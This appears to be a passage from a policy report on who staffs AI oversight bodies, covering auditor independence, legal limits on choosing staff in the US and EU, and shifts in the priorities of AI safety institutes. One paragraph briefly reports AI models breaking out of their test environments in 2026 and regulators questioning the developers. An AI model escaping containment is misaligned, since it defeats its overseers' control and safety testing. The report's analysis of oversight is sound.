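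*Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (Morrison Foerster, July 2026) describes Illinois's law as the first to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028. The developer must arrange the audit, which would normally mean that it also selects and pays the auditor.

Companies commonly pay their own auditors in financial auditing, but this gives the auditor a reason to keep the client happy. In the factory study, auditors recorded fewer violations when the supplier paid them. An AI developer that pays its auditor is in the same position as the supplier. Whatever the auditors' backgrounds, the state could reduce the problem by assigning them or paying them from a common fund.

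It is too early to describe the auditors as a group. Few people have examined a frontier developer from the inside, so audit firms will probably compete with the government institutes and the developers for the same specialists. The firms can pay more than the institutes.

### Legal limits on choosing staff

A US agency that wanted more women or Black people among its AI inspectors could not simply reserve posts for them. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 bars employers, including federal agencies, from making hiring decisions because of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. The Constitution also restricts public employers, and courts examine racial preferences especially strictly. Courts ordered the quotas that transformed some police forces as remedies for past discrimination, and a new AI regulator has no such history.

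Agencies have more room to choose people for their skills. A testing institute that needs to check answers in Swahili can require applicants to speak it and advertise where Swahili speakers are likely to see the posting, but it can't use the language requirement as a pretext for choosing by national origin.

Federal law forbids managers to favour or reject career staff because of their party. The SEC has an exception for its top posts, where no more than three commissioners may come from one party, but CAISI has no similar rule. Federal advisory committees must be "fairly balanced" in the points of view they represent, a requirement that covers opinions and expertise, not demographic groups.

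EU law allows somewhat more preference by sex. In *Kalanke* (1995), the EU's Court of Justice rejected a German rule that automatically preferred women to equally qualified men in grades where women were under-represented. In *Marschall* (1997), it accepted a similar rule because an employer could still choose the man if reasons specific to him outweighed the preference. In *Abrahamsson* (2000), it rejected a rule that favoured less qualified candidates.

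The Scientific Panel's tie-break resembles the rule in *Kalanke* because it has no explicit exception. But those cases concerned jobs, and panel members are part-time advisers, so the same limits may not apply. The tie-break may also matter little in practice, because two experts in different fields are seldom clearly equal in their qualifications.

The EU's Staff Regulations call for recruiting on the broadest possible geographical basis but forbid reserving posts for citizens of any one country, so the AI Office can't have national quotas like the Scientific Panel's. Neither the office nor the panel has to balance political parties or ethnic groups, and EU law generally prohibits discrimination on either ground.

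As a result, the law most often requires the new European bodies to balance their members by country and sex. The enforcement studies in earlier sections mostly concern sex, race, party and former employers. None tested whether experts from different European countries would judge the same AI model differently, although the research on safety ratings found that raters' countries made some difference.

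### Whether composition has changed any body's priorities

No causal study appears to have examined how staff affect the decisions of any AI oversight body. The bodies are new, have made few decisions, and do not assign cases at random. The EU AI Office has had its main powers for only four months. For now, the evidence consists of individual episodes that have more than one explanation.

An expert group wrote the EU's ethics guidelines for AI, published in 2019. Von Knebel reports that only four of its 52 members were ethicists, and that one participant complained of "extreme industrial weight". The group dropped proposed "red lines" against autonomous weapons and the surveillance of citizens after industry representatives asked for a more positive vision. This is consistent with the view that composition mattered, but we can't know whether a group with more ethicists would have kept the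 red lines. The Commission wanted voluntary guidelines, which may also have discouraged outright bans. The AI Act later prohibited some practices, such as social scoring, so the group's composition did not prevent later bans.

The Scientific Panel has already contributed to one enforcement matter. After AI models broke out of their test environments in the summer of 2026, panel members suggested questions for the AI Office to put to OpenAI and Anthropic. The companies had to say how often their models had breached containment, whether this had affected the EU, and what they had changed since. According to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*, the panel also plans to work on cyberattacks, manipulation, weapons and loss of control.

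These choices show little sign of the members' backgrounds. Any competent panel would probably have asked about the escapes, which were front-page news, and the planned subjects closely follow the Commission's list of systemic risks. The law and the AI Office had largely decided that the members would study manipulation, for example, though their backgrounds may affect how they study it.

The law can also stop staff from acting on a risk they all recognise. Uuk, again citing the New York Times, reports that it was unclear whether the AI Act could be enforced over one of the escapes, because the Act generally exempts testing before a model's release. Different staff at the AI Office would have faced the same exemption.

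The clearest changes in priorities so far have come from politicians. In 2023 the British government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* listed biased outputs and systemic discrimination among the harms the new institute would investigate. In February 2025 the government renamed it the AI Security Institute and announced that it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. Hogarth remained chair and Leung also stayed, so new leaders do not explain the change in priorities. The institute later described its remit as clearer and more focused.

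The change may have been smaller than the announcement implied. Hogarth said at the time that the institute had focused on security from the start. If so, ministers partly confirmed a choice the staff had already made, and the staff's backgrounds in AI laboratories and intelligence could have influenced that choice. The episode shows that a government can remove a subject from an institute's agenda without replacing its staff, though the staff may still have influenced the rest of the agenda.

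The American institute went through a similar change in June 2025, when Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the US AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. He told it to concentrate on national security risks, such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, and on helping American companies compete. Three months earlier, Wired had reported that the institute's parent agency had sent its outside research partners a new agreement, which no longer mentioned AI safety or fairness and asked them to reduce "ideological bias". The agency had given the same partners new instructions. At the institute itself, the effect of new instructions is harder to separate from that of new leadership, because its first director, Elizabeth Kelly, had left in February.

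A Labour government in Britain and a Republican one in the United States moved away from research on discrimination within a few months of each other. If the two institutes turn out to have published fewer tests for bias after 2025, researchers will have to rule out these orders as the cause before attributing the drop to a change in staff.

Budgets can have the same effect as orders. Britain's AI Security Institute receives almost four times as much money as the Equality and Human Rights Commission. The commission's staff may well care more about biased hiring software than the institute's staff do, but they also have to deal with every other kind of discrimination.
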